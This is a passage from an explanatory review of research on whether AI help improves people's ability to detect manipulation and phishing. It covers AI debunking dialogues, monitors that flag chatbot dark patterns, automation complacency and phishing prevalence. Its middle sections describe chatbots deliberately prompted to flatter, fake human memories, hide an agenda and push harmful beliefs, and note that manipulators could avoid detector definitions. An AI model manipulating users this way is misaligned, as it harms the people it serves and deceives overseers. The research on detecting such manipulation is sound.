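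In the first of the two main studies, belief in the chosen theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief showed no further significant change ten days or two months later. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points immediately after the conversation.

These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things. Costello and colleagues found that the effects of AI dialogue last for months, but they retested the same belief that the AI had argued against. To keep the new view, a participant only has to remember the conclusion, or that there was a good answer to the old evidence. Rani and colleagues found that nothing useful lasts for two weeks, but they tested people on pairs that the AI had never discussed, where remembering a conclusion doesn't help. Similarly, if an assistant convinces a clerk that one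 invoice was fake, the clerk may believe it for years and still pay a different fake invoice a few days later.

The way the conspiracy dialogues work suggests that they would teach people little about detection. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation. As Rani and colleagues summarise it, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without offering counterevidence. The conversations worked by giving people facts about a particular theory, and facts about how aircraft leave vapour trails are of little use against a rumour about an election.

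The effect spread to other conspiracy theories, but it was much smaller for those the AI had not argued against. In the first study, Costello and colleagues also asked about fifteen widespread theories that the conversation had mostly not touched. Average belief in them fell by about 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Among the theories that people had believed beforehand, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group, and a difference of about 5 points remained after two months.

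This drop in belief may not reflect better detection, because all fifteen theories were false. People would believe them less if they had learned to weigh evidence, but also if they had become more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general, which would make them worse at recognising true ones. A few participants chose to discuss a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme of mind-control experiments, and their belief in it did not significantly fall. The AI evidently distinguished true conspiracies from false ones, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show that the participants could have done so without it.

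The exact figures call for some caution because in 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the article. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20%, and that this reduction lasts for two months and extends to unrelated theories. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

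A later project came closer to testing transfer because it followed up with participants after a new event. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking with the chatbot lowered confidence in those beliefs by around seven points compared with a control conversation.

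Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life there was a second, and the researchers surveyed the earlier participants about it. Those who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the public would never hear the truth. The chatbot had therefore affected people's views of an event it had not discussed, though the second attempt closely resembled the first, and a similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive. The survey question also can't distinguish better judgement from greater trust, because someone who had become more willing to accept official accounts would give the same answer as someone who had learned to ask for evidence.

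## Live warnings about manipulative chatbots

In the studies described so far, the AI helped people judge claims and stories that somebody else had written. An assistant can also monitor its user's conversation with another chatbot and warn the user when that chatbot starts to manipulate them. Two trials in 2026 tested such warnings, and in both, warned people resisted the chatbot better than unwarned people. Neither trial tested whether they could still do so after the warnings stopped.

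### AI Watchdog

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in the form of a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat window. After each exchange, a separate language model checks the chatbot's reply for five "dark patterns", meaning tricks that steer people against their own interests. These are flattery, favouring a brand, pretending to have human memories or feelings, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. When the model finds one, the dog barks and the user sees a message with the name of the suspected pattern and a request to think again about the exchange, but no instruction on what to decide.

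In the trial, 150 American participants used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. The researchers had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to be manipulative, and participants made a decision after each of the ten. In one, the chatbot praised Hotel A as a boutique gem and described Hotel B in a single flat sentence, although Hotel A cost more and had lower ratings, which anyone could check on Google. Choosing Hotel A counted as following the chatbot's manipulative recommendation.

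A control group of 30 had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns before the chat but got no warnings during it. One of these groups also had to write a manipulative message. The last two groups had no briefing but got the barking dog's warnings during the chat. One could dismiss each warning with a click, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Steered recommendations followed | Manipulative replies flagged by the user |
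|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning, can be dismissed | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount compared with no help. The drop was 18 percentage points, and the spread of the scores implies a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28. The researchers had predicted that the warning that required a reply would protect people best, but it seems not to have helped. However, the trial was too small to rank the four kinds of help. The gap between the two live warnings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.194), as could the smaller gap between the dismissible warning and the briefings.

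Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 120 of the 150 never flagged a manipulative reply. Surprisingly, the median number of manipulative replies flagged (last column) was zero in every group, including the group whose choices had changed most.

Flagging probably understates what people noticed, because it was optional. Somebody whose dog has just barked at a message has little reason to flag it as well, and somebody who has just typed a reply to the dog has even less, which may be why that group flagged least. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues also asked everyone afterwards how present dark patterns had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. People with the dismissible warning had seen the dog bark about 13 times, and they gave an average of 3.12. The control group, which had seen no warnings at all, gave 3.51. (The difference is well within chance.)

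So the warnings changed people's choices but had no measurable effect on what they thought had happened to them. A warning may work mainly by making people pause before they accept a suggestion. It may also make them reject more suggestions, whether good or bad. The trial can't rule this out because it reports compliance only for the steered decisions, although people also made choices after honest replies. In the hotel task, half of the control group chose Hotel A, compared with only 13% of the group with dismissible warnings. That doesn't settle the question either, because a person who had simply stopped trusting the chatbot would have chosen Hotel B without checking any ratings.

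### DISARM

DISARM, the system by Smith and colleagues, gives the user much more to learn from because it labels each manipulative reply with its tactic and hidden incentive. It doesn't interrupt the chat until the chatbot's third reply. It then shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, names the type of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social), and tags any earlier replies that used a tactic. After a short tutorial, users decide whether to open the explanations. They can also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that counts the tactics and incentives so far.

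The 488 participants each picked a subject they had no firm view on, such as how to manage their money, and exchanged seven to ten messages with an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent was told to push them towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. Participants rated how true the belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

On average, the 250 people without labels moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim, and the 238 people with labels moved 3.3 points. The difference of 12 points is 78% of 15.3, the headline figure. Allowing for differences between topics, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7.9 to 16.3 points, well above zero. Individuals varied widely, though. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, about three in ten people with labels still moved further than the average person without them.

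Here awareness did rise along with resistance. People who saw the labels rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and were much less inclined to think the agent meant well. But the interface had just told them that the agent was manipulating them and why, so they may only have been repeating what was on the screen. Smith and colleagues also collected a better measure of recognition by asking everyone, before revealing the agent's aim, what they thought it had been trying to achieve. The unlabelled group's answers would show how many people work this out alone, but the team reserved the question for exploratory analysis and reports no results from it.

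Judging by the transcripts, people don't seem to have become expert at confronting a manipulator. The team sorted all 1,927 messages from the labelled group by how the writer responded to the agent. The writer went along with the agent in 40.5% of them, argued with the substance of its advice in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. These figures are a slightly unfair test of the labels, because people sent roughly three of their eight or so messages before any label appeared. The team didn't sort the unlabelled group's messages, so there is no way to tell whether the labels changed how people replied.

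### Resisting without recognising, and the reverse

People can also recognise an attempt to steer them and go along with it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without any disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book. With an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the warning and labels roughly doubled people's average score for identifying the promoted books, from 17.9% to 35.1%, with anyone who noticed no steering scored as zero. Because the promoted books were chosen at random, they were no worse than the others on average, and some participants may have seen the label and reasonably not minded.

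Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar gap with flattery. They had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to apologise. A small effect is possible, as the intervals extend to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banner left that feeling intact. Flattery was also the most effective pattern in the AI Watchdog trial, where people followed it 77% of the time and flagged it 4%.

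The most important evidence about learning comes from a much cruder warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Beforehand, some participants read a few sentences saying that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning, which described no specific argument or trick other than one-sidedness, reduced attitude change by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect.

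Knowing only that a chatbot may have an agenda can give people a good deal of protection, because they can discount everything it says without being able to identify the manipulative sentence. Once the warning is gone, they lose that reason for discounting and are no better at spotting manipulation than before. So a smaller belief shift under a warning isn't evidence of learning.

It also raises the question of which part of DISARM produced the effect. The explanations might have taught people to see what the agent was doing, or the opening notice might have been enough by itself. Smith and colleagues tested all the parts together and say that they can't attribute the effect to any one of them. The difference between DISARM's 78% and Orchinik and Rand's 48% doesn't show how much the explanations added, because the agents, topics and measures all differed.

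People might still come away with some general suspicion. After the DISARM trial, agreement that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 (out of 7) among people who had seen labels, and hardly at all among the others, although by then both groups knew what the agent had been doing. Orchinik and Rand's warning caused no significant fall in trust in AI. It is unknown whether such suspicion would lead people to dismiss good advice, because neither the DISARM nor the AI Watchdog trial gave anyone an honest chatbot for comparison.

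### Where the labels come from

DISARM's labels were unusually good because they came from the manipulative agent itself. Before each reply, the agent had to write a plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues chose this "oracle design" to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. Scammers won't supply such a plan, and a chatbot that learned to flatter during training may not have one.

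A real product would have to infer the tactics from the text of the conversation. The team piloted this on 100 replies, using a language model as the classifier and two of the researchers as human annotators. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters when most replies are manipulative, because two annotators who each flag 80% of replies at random will agree on 68% of them. A kappa of 0.1 would mean that they agreed on 71%. The classifier's kappa with the humans ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, so their agreement was close to chance.

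The humans didn't agree very well with each other either, with kappas from 0.352 to 0.486. Part of the difficulty is that readers differ on whether a sentence is manipulative, and a better model won't change that. The pilot tested one classifier on a small sample, so it doesn't show how well a purpose-built detector could do. But it does mean that nobody should expect a 78% reduction from a version of DISARM that has to read the text, because that version would miss some tactics and put labels on honest advice.

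AI Watchdog did work from the text, and its detector performed far better. The researchers tried nine open-weight models on a set of 90 replies and chose Llama 3.3, which matched their script on 92% of them. In the trial, the match rate fell to about 80%. In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector caught an estimated 87% of the scripted manipulations and wrongly flagged an estimated 23% of the other replies, a d' of about 1.9. Nearly a third of its warnings were for replies scripted to be harmless. Few of those replies were actually manipulative, since human coders found dark patterns in only 2% of a sample of such replies.

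Even this may overstate the detector's performance, since the chatbot and the detector worked from matching definitions. For one pattern, the chatbot's instructions were to claim a lived memory, such as the smell of bread, and the detector's were to look for claims of memory or lived experience. The human coders also found these manipulations easy to recognise, with a kappa of 0.78 between them. By contrast, Smith and colleagues made their agent subtler after people in early interviews saw through it, and it could draw on 17 tactics. A manipulator outside the laboratory would have good reason to avoid behaviour that fits the detector's definitions.

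Detector errors affect learning as well as protection. Someone who studies DISARM's explanations sees examples that are correct, or at least match what the agent intended. With a poor detector, the same person would learn to mistake ordinary politeness for flattery and to accept threats the detector missed. Wrong warnings can also do direct harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with a wearable fact-checker in which false alerts steered people away from accurate information.

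### The test that nobody has run

Both trials ended before anyone talked to another manipulative chatbot without the warnings they had been given, so neither measured how well people detect manipulation once warnings stop. The AI Watchdog participants took part in one sitting of 30 to 40 minutes, and those with a live monitor had it throughout. In the DISARM trial, people finished one conversation, answered questions about it and then learned what the agent had been doing, all in about half an hour. Smith and colleagues call for a study of whether the effect persists, strengthens or fades with repeated exposure.

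The two AI Watchdog groups that had only a briefing come closest to an unaided test. They chatted without live warnings and followed about 60% of the steers, compared with 71.7% in the control group. The difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073 for each group). But this comparison tests what people take from a short lesson a few minutes later, so it can't show what they learn from live warnings.

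In a slightly more relevant experiment, *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people spend about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a persuasive chatbot with no labels. Among the 274 participants, those who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, though the interval runs from 4% to 65%. The odds fell for a charity appeal as well as for a scam, which looks more like general resistance than an ability to tell the two apart. Participants talked to the chatbot in the same session as the training, so Fan and colleagues call for longer studies.

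Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, followed 120 people for a week to find out whether the effects of earlier manipulation lasted, but no group received a warning. No study from 2026 appears to have combined a period of live warnings, a delay, and a new manipulative chatbot without labels.

Such a study could start from the DISARM trial. Researchers would bar the manipulative agent from using one tactic, say false scarcity, and randomly assign people to talk to it with full labels, with only the opening notice, or with no warning. A week later, everyone would talk to a different chatbot about a different subject, with no labels. This chatbot would be honest with half of each group and manipulate the other half, mainly through false scarcity. At the end, everyone would say what they thought the chatbot's goal was.

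Comparing the full-label and no-warning groups would give an Epistemic Transfer Effect for resistance to manipulation. If people who had seen labels resisted the manipulative chatbot better and took the honest one's advice as readily as anyone else, they would have learned something that transfers. If they resisted both, they would only have become more suspicious. If they did no better than people who never had a warning, the protection would have lasted only as long as the labels did. They might also do worse, perhaps because they had come to treat unlabeled messages as safe. The notice-only group would show whether the explanations taught anything beyond the fact that chatbots can manipulate.

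The debriefing is the hardest part to arrange. Smith and colleagues told everyone about the agent's tactics and aim on the same day, as they should after pushing people towards harmful beliefs. In a week-long study, a same-day debriefing would teach the unlabelled group much of what the labels were supposed to teach. Postponing it would leave people with bad advice about money or mental health for a week. One compromise would be to correct the advice immediately in every group and explain the tactics only at the end. The correction would make everyone a little warier in the second conversation, but by about the same amount in each group.

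If shifts varied as much as they did in the DISARM trial, the study would also need about 250 people in each group facing the manipulative chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting effect of 6 points, half the original 12. If only a quarter of the original effect survived the week, it would need about 1,000 per group, roughly four times as many as Smith and colleagues had.

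## When protection is reliable and attacks are rare

In both trials of live warnings, participants finished within about 40 minutes. In ordinary use, an assistant runs for months and is usually right, and over that time its users can become less watchful without forgetting what they know. The clerk may stop examining messages because the assistant already does. The assistant may also block so many fakes that the clerk starts to assume any odd message in the inbox is innocent. Or the clerk may feel protected and take more risks. Any of these changes would let more attacks through at work, but they should wear off at different speeds once the protection ends.

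### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency. In a desktop flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the instruments for faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch.

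Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe the task in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), an earlier report on 24 adults that appears to cover the main part of the same work. The screen showed four gauges, and 16 times in every ten minutes a pointer drifted from its normal position. Usually the system detected the drift, lit a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the system missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

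For half of the participants, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes, so on average it caught the same share of faults for both halves.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly at catching the faults the system had missed. In every later ten-minute block, the people with the changing system caught more of them. After 40 minutes they were catching more than 80% of the missed faults, while the rate for people with the unchanging system stayed low.

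Lack of ability can't explain the difference. Both halves had caught most faults during practice, when they watched the gauges without automation. When the gauges were the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught missed faults very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed. They could see a drifting pointer, but they didn't look for one when they had other work. A clerk who sorts mail between phone calls is in a similar position. Experience may not prevent this, because Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

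More surprisingly, people whose system always missed 7 faults in 16 were no more watchful than people whose system always missed 2. Each of these subgroups had only about six people, though, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference. The researchers' explanation is that people quickly form a fixed opinion of a device that always behaves the same way. If so, a mediocre filter could make people as complacent as an excellent one, as long as it performed consistently. This doesn't mean a firm should make its filter less predictable, because the only way to do that is to let in attacks it could have stopped.

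These results may not apply directly to email. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, though they also told them to watch for missed faults. Both halves received these instructions, so they can't explain the gap between the halves, but they may explain some of the neglect. The system also missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, whereas a good mail filter may miss a few attacks a year. Some experiments also find no complacency. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people whose computer aid occasionally failed were no less alert than people without an aid, and no worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft.

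### How quickly people start looking again

The 1992 report comes closest to measuring how fast complacency ends after the automation is turned off. For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers shut the system down to imitate a complete failure. People who had worked with the unchanging system then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people who had worked with the changing one.

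That shortfall has at least two possible causes besides lingering complacency. Participants apparently had to infer from the absence of red lights that the system had failed, and some may have been slow to do so. The people with the changing system had also spent two hours finding drifting pointers and seeing them snap back when they pressed the right key, and may have become better at it. If so, the others did worse partly because they had learned less.

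The same report includes an experiment in which people knew when they were back in control. They did a task by hand for ten minutes, handed it to the automation for ten minutes and then took it back, four times over. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance after the return to manual control. But each task was automated for only six people, and ten minutes is little time to form a habit.

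Taking over a task from automation for a short time can also make people more watchful after the automation comes back on. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes an experiment in which everyone was poor at catching the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. One group then watched the engine instruments by hand for ten minutes, and a second group did so only if their monitoring had been poor. Both groups caught significantly more failures afterwards than people whose automation had stayed on. The equivalent for the clerk might be a morning of sorting unfiltered but harmless practice mail.

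So complacency that builds up in minutes can recede just as quickly, at least partly. No comparable experiment appears to have taken a mail filter away from people who had relied on it for a year, so it is unknown whether their complacency would recede as fast. A clerk who has stopped checking every sender's address may have to rebuild the habit even after hearing that the filter is off.

### Wrong verdicts on email

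The cockpit system failed by staying silent, but an AI assistant can also give a wrong answer that its user accepts. Parasuraman and Manzey's review treats this as a closely related problem called automation bias, which includes both overlooking what a decision aid fails to mention and acting on its bad advice.

In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) asked 295 Americans to judge four emails. They gave 140 of them a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and told them to use it. The team had deliberately picked two emails that the model judged correctly and two that it got wrong.

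| Email | GPT-3.5's label when the team chose the email | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Netflix notice | Right | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Personal story about a flooded bathroom | Right | 58.5% | 62.2% |
| Genuine Amazon request for card details | Wrong | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| Dubious offer of remote work | Wrong | 95.5% | 96.8% |

Overall accuracy was 72.5% without the chatbot and 70.8% with it, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Nearly everyone in the chatbot group still called the job offer spam, and 88.6% said they agreed with the chatbot's answers about that email, so at least 85% must have done both. That makes little sense if the chatbot had mistakenly told them the offer was legitimate. The high share who called it spam may therefore not show that people ignored a mistake by the chatbot.

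The most likely explanation is that the chatbot often didn't vouch for the job offer. Participants asked about the email in their own words, and a language model can give different answers to differently worded questions. One participant came away from the job offer with a lesson about offers that seem too good to be true, which they would be unlikely to learn from a chatbot that had vouched for it. The scoring was also lenient, because participants could choose several labels and only one had to be correct. The job offer is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to a wrong verdict.

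The Amazon email is a better test, but most people misjudged it even without help. It asked the customer to reply with the type of card and its last two digits, and almost everybody in both groups cited this request as a reason for their answer. A chatbot that called the message phishing would have confirmed a suspicion they already had. The fall of 8.8 points may be a small effect of that confirmation, or it may be chance (p = 0.071).

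The reasons people gave for their answers are more informative about vigilance. For the fake Netflix notice, 89.7% of people without the chatbot mentioned the sender's address and 76.1% mentioned the link. With the chatbot, only 45.0% mentioned the address and 32.1% the link, and people more often mentioned the wording and the request for information. Chatbot users may have looked less at the address and the link, or they may have looked but repeated the chatbot's reasons instead of giving their own. This difference didn't affect accuracy on such an obvious fake, but in a well-written one, the address or the link may be the only thing wrong.

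In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors better by choosing what advice people saw. They had 489 people judge emails with and without guidance. One group received generic tips, another accurate advice about the particular email, and a third similar advice with occasional errors of the kind an automated system would make. Advice about the particular email helped more than generic tips, but errors in it could make people less accurate. Saka's summary, *Phishing User Guidance*, goes further, concluding that wrong advice can do more harm than good.

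Explaining a model's decisions may not stop people from relying on it too much. Morales Flores and colleagues describe an earlier spam experiment in which people agreed with a highly accurate model even when it was wrong. The explanations did not make participants more accurate, and in some cases seemed to make them more likely to follow the model's errors.

None of these experiments shows that people had become less able to judge email. People can follow bad advice because they didn't check it, or because they checked and couldn't tell it was wrong. In either case, the advice stops misleading them once they stop receiving it. A later test without the assistant would show whether they go back to looking at addresses and links, which is what matters at that point, but neither Morales Flores nor Saka and their colleagues report one.

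### When fakes are rare

People can also become less watchful without relying on a tool. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A clerk at a firm that is rarely attacked could show this effect as strongly as a clerk with an excellent filter, because almost all the mail they each see is legitimate.

Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested the effect with email in 2018. In a simulated office job, each participant dealt with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock infer that the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain, which they call a "prevalence paradox".

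The experiment was small, with 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Each participant at the 1% rate met three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, the most striking result rests on about 33 encounters with an attack.

A fall in accuracy could come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion. Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect the criterion to move, because the best place for the threshold depends on how common fakes are:

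best c = ln[(honest messages ÷ fake messages) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose first that misses and false alarms are equally bad. The clerk from the earlier example, whose d' is 1.68, then makes the fewest mistakes by behaving as follows.

| Share of messages that are fake | Best criterion (c) | Fakes missed | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
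| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 49% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1.75 | 82% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.74 | 97% | 0.02% |

The clerk is equally skilled in every row. When only one message in 100 is fake, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should accept nearly everything, and will therefore miss nearly every attack.

Paying a fraudster costs a firm far more than ringing a supplier to check. If one miss costs as much as 99 false alarms, the best criterion at the 1% rate returns to 0 and the clerk again catches 80% of fakes. But in 300 messages the clerk would then query about 59 honest ones to catch two or three fakes, and few offices would tolerate that for long. Some of the prevalence effect may therefore be a sensible response to how people's time is valued at work. It becomes a mistake when the clerk has forgotten how much a miss would cost.

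The evidence from email doesn't settle whether the criterion really moves like this. A later replication attempt used real emails, and more of them, with fakes at 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%. It showed no significant difference between the groups in sensitivity, criterion or the share of fakes missed. A moderate effect could still exist, because it would be hard to detect with so few fakes at the lowest rates. But the evidence for a prevalence effect in phishing now comes from one small experiment that this attempt failed to replicate, with support from other monitoring tasks. Using a simulated cyber-defence job, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues found in *Cyber Vigilance* that performance depended on how often threats appeared and how quickly events followed one another. They warn that attackers could exploit this by targeting the person watching the screen instead of the machine.

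Even a strong prevalence effect would rarely make a filter harmful while it is running. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 emails, of which 200 are fake, and its staff miss 20% of the fakes, so 40 attacks succeed. A filter then removes 190 of the fakes, leaving ten among 810 messages, or about 1.2%. Even if the staff missed all ten, the firm would suffer only a quarter as many successful attacks as before.

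The danger comes when the filter stops working and the 190 fakes start arriving again. The clerk's criterion should loosen as fakes become common, but only if the clerk notices the change by recognising some of them or hearing about the losses. This could take longer than recovery from complacency, because an announcement may not be enough. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* measured sensitivity and criterion separately in two experiments. In one of them, telling people what share of the emails was phishing made no evident difference to their performance. If experience matters more than information, the first days without a filter would be the most dangerous.

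Nobody seems to have measured this recovery with email. Sawyer and Hancock exposed each participant to only one attack rate, so nobody in their experiment went from rare attacks to common ones. Ordinary tests of phishing detection could easily miss the problem too, since they often contain as many fakes as legitimate messages. People who expect half the messages to be fake will be suspicious from the start, even if attacks have been rare in their own inboxes.

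Firms could in principle keep fakes common by planting harmless ones. But raising the share of fakes from almost nothing to 5% would take two or three planted messages every day for someone who receives 50 emails a day.

### Feeling protected

People may also take more risks because they believe they are protected. Researchers call this risk compensation, and a familiar example is a driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes. It differs from complacency because the person may still notice the threat. A clerk may find a message suspicious and open it anyway, assuming the IT department would prevent any real damage.

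The most relevant field evidence comes from a study of training rather than filtering. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 employees, which sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff over 15 months. When people fell for one, for instance by entering a password, a random half of them saw a web page that explained what they had done and which clues they had missed, and offered tips, a video and quizzes. Reading it was voluntary. The other half saw no such page.

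The half assigned to the page did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in the other half, and took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155. In the half assigned to the page, 801 employees clicked on at least two of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Clicks rose only from about 5.2% to 6.1% of all emails sent, but with so many employees, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company assigned the page at random, so the two halves should have been equally gullible beforehand.

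To find out why, the team sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants and received 151 complete replies. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said they had felt the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest a false sense of security as one possible explanation. Some people may have thought the page had just saved them from a real attack, and others may have had too much faith in the company's defences generally.

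The questionnaire can't show that this is why people clicked. Only about one participant in eight both did something dangerous and was in the half that saw the page. If the 151 respondents were typical, about 19 of them had seen it, so the percentages probably describe a small number of people. The replies were anonymous, and the paper does not compare the later clicks of people who felt safe with those of people who chose other answers, such as feeling embarrassed or concerned. Feeling that "the organization is protecting me online" may also just mean approving of a firm that trains its staff, rather than believing that a dangerous email could do no harm.

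The difference may also have a cause other than people feeling safe. People who saw the page learned that the email had been an exercise, while the other half were never told this about the emails they fell for. People who know the company sends fake phishing may click on the next odd message out of curiosity, expecting another test. The company didn't record whether the passwords people entered were real, so some of the 2,730 dangerous actions could even have been people typing nonsense into a page they knew was fake. If this explains the difference, the page may have harmed people's handling of real attacks less than the totals suggest.

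*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports a broadly similar result from a university. It analysed 17 rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 staff, in which everyone who clicked saw a page of advice. People who had clicked in one round clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Most of this gap existed because some people are always more likely to click, but the researchers estimate that the click and the advice page together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

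People who spent time on the advice were also more likely to click again than people who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues think a mistake without consequences may embolden people. But people chose whether to read the advice or dismiss it, and everyone who clicked saw it, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having clicked.

The little evidence on AI help doesn't show people becoming bolder. In the trial by Morales Flores and colleagues, 71.4% of people with the chatbot rated opening a spam email as very or extremely risky, compared with 59.4% of people without it. Risk compensation would produce the opposite result, though this was one of many comparisons and only just significant (p = 0.038). People with the chatbot were no more confident in their own ability to spot spam. They did trust chatbots more, with 86.4% expecting accurate answers, compared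 with 54.8% of the others. People who trust the assistant and still fear the attack may stay careful as long as they can consult it.

A feeling of being protected should fade when people learn that the protection is gone, but they may not learn it. A clerk who moves to a new employer, for example, may assume that its IT department filters email as well as the last one did. The feeling may also outlast the event that produced it. The university's rounds of fake phishing were nearly three months apart on average, so if the advice page did embolden people, the effect lasted more than a few days.

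Lain and colleagues could almost have measured what happens when protection ends. Besides the training page, the company randomly assigned warning banners. Staff whose fake emails carried no banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for an equally large group with a short banner and 1,289 for another with a detailed banner. The detailed banner, which listed reasons for suspicion, was not significantly better than the short one. The company added these experimental banners only to the fake emails, so for these staff a banner always meant a fake.

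After a year of this, people might have come to treat a message without a banner as safe. The company kept the banners on until the end, so it didn't find out. It could have left the banner off the last fake email for half of the staff who were used to one, and compared their click rate with that of people who had never had banners. With about 4,900 people in each group, it would have had a nearly 90% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 10% to 12%.

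## Warnings and lessons designed to teach

In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025) built a browser warning that explains why a web page is suspicious. They showed it to people four times and then, unlike the company in Lain's study, removed the warnings and tested the same people on new pages. These people caught far more fakes than people who had seen ordinary warnings. Protection can therefore make people better at detecting fakes themselves, at least for the next few minutes.

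### How PhishXplain works

Chrome, Firefox and Safari use Google Safe Browsing, a service that flags dangerous websites. Its standard warning identifies a page as possibly deceptive but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. PhishXplain replaces this warning with one that includes an explanation. It relies on the browser's existing protection to flag pages, then passes each flagged page's address and code to a small language model on the user's computer.

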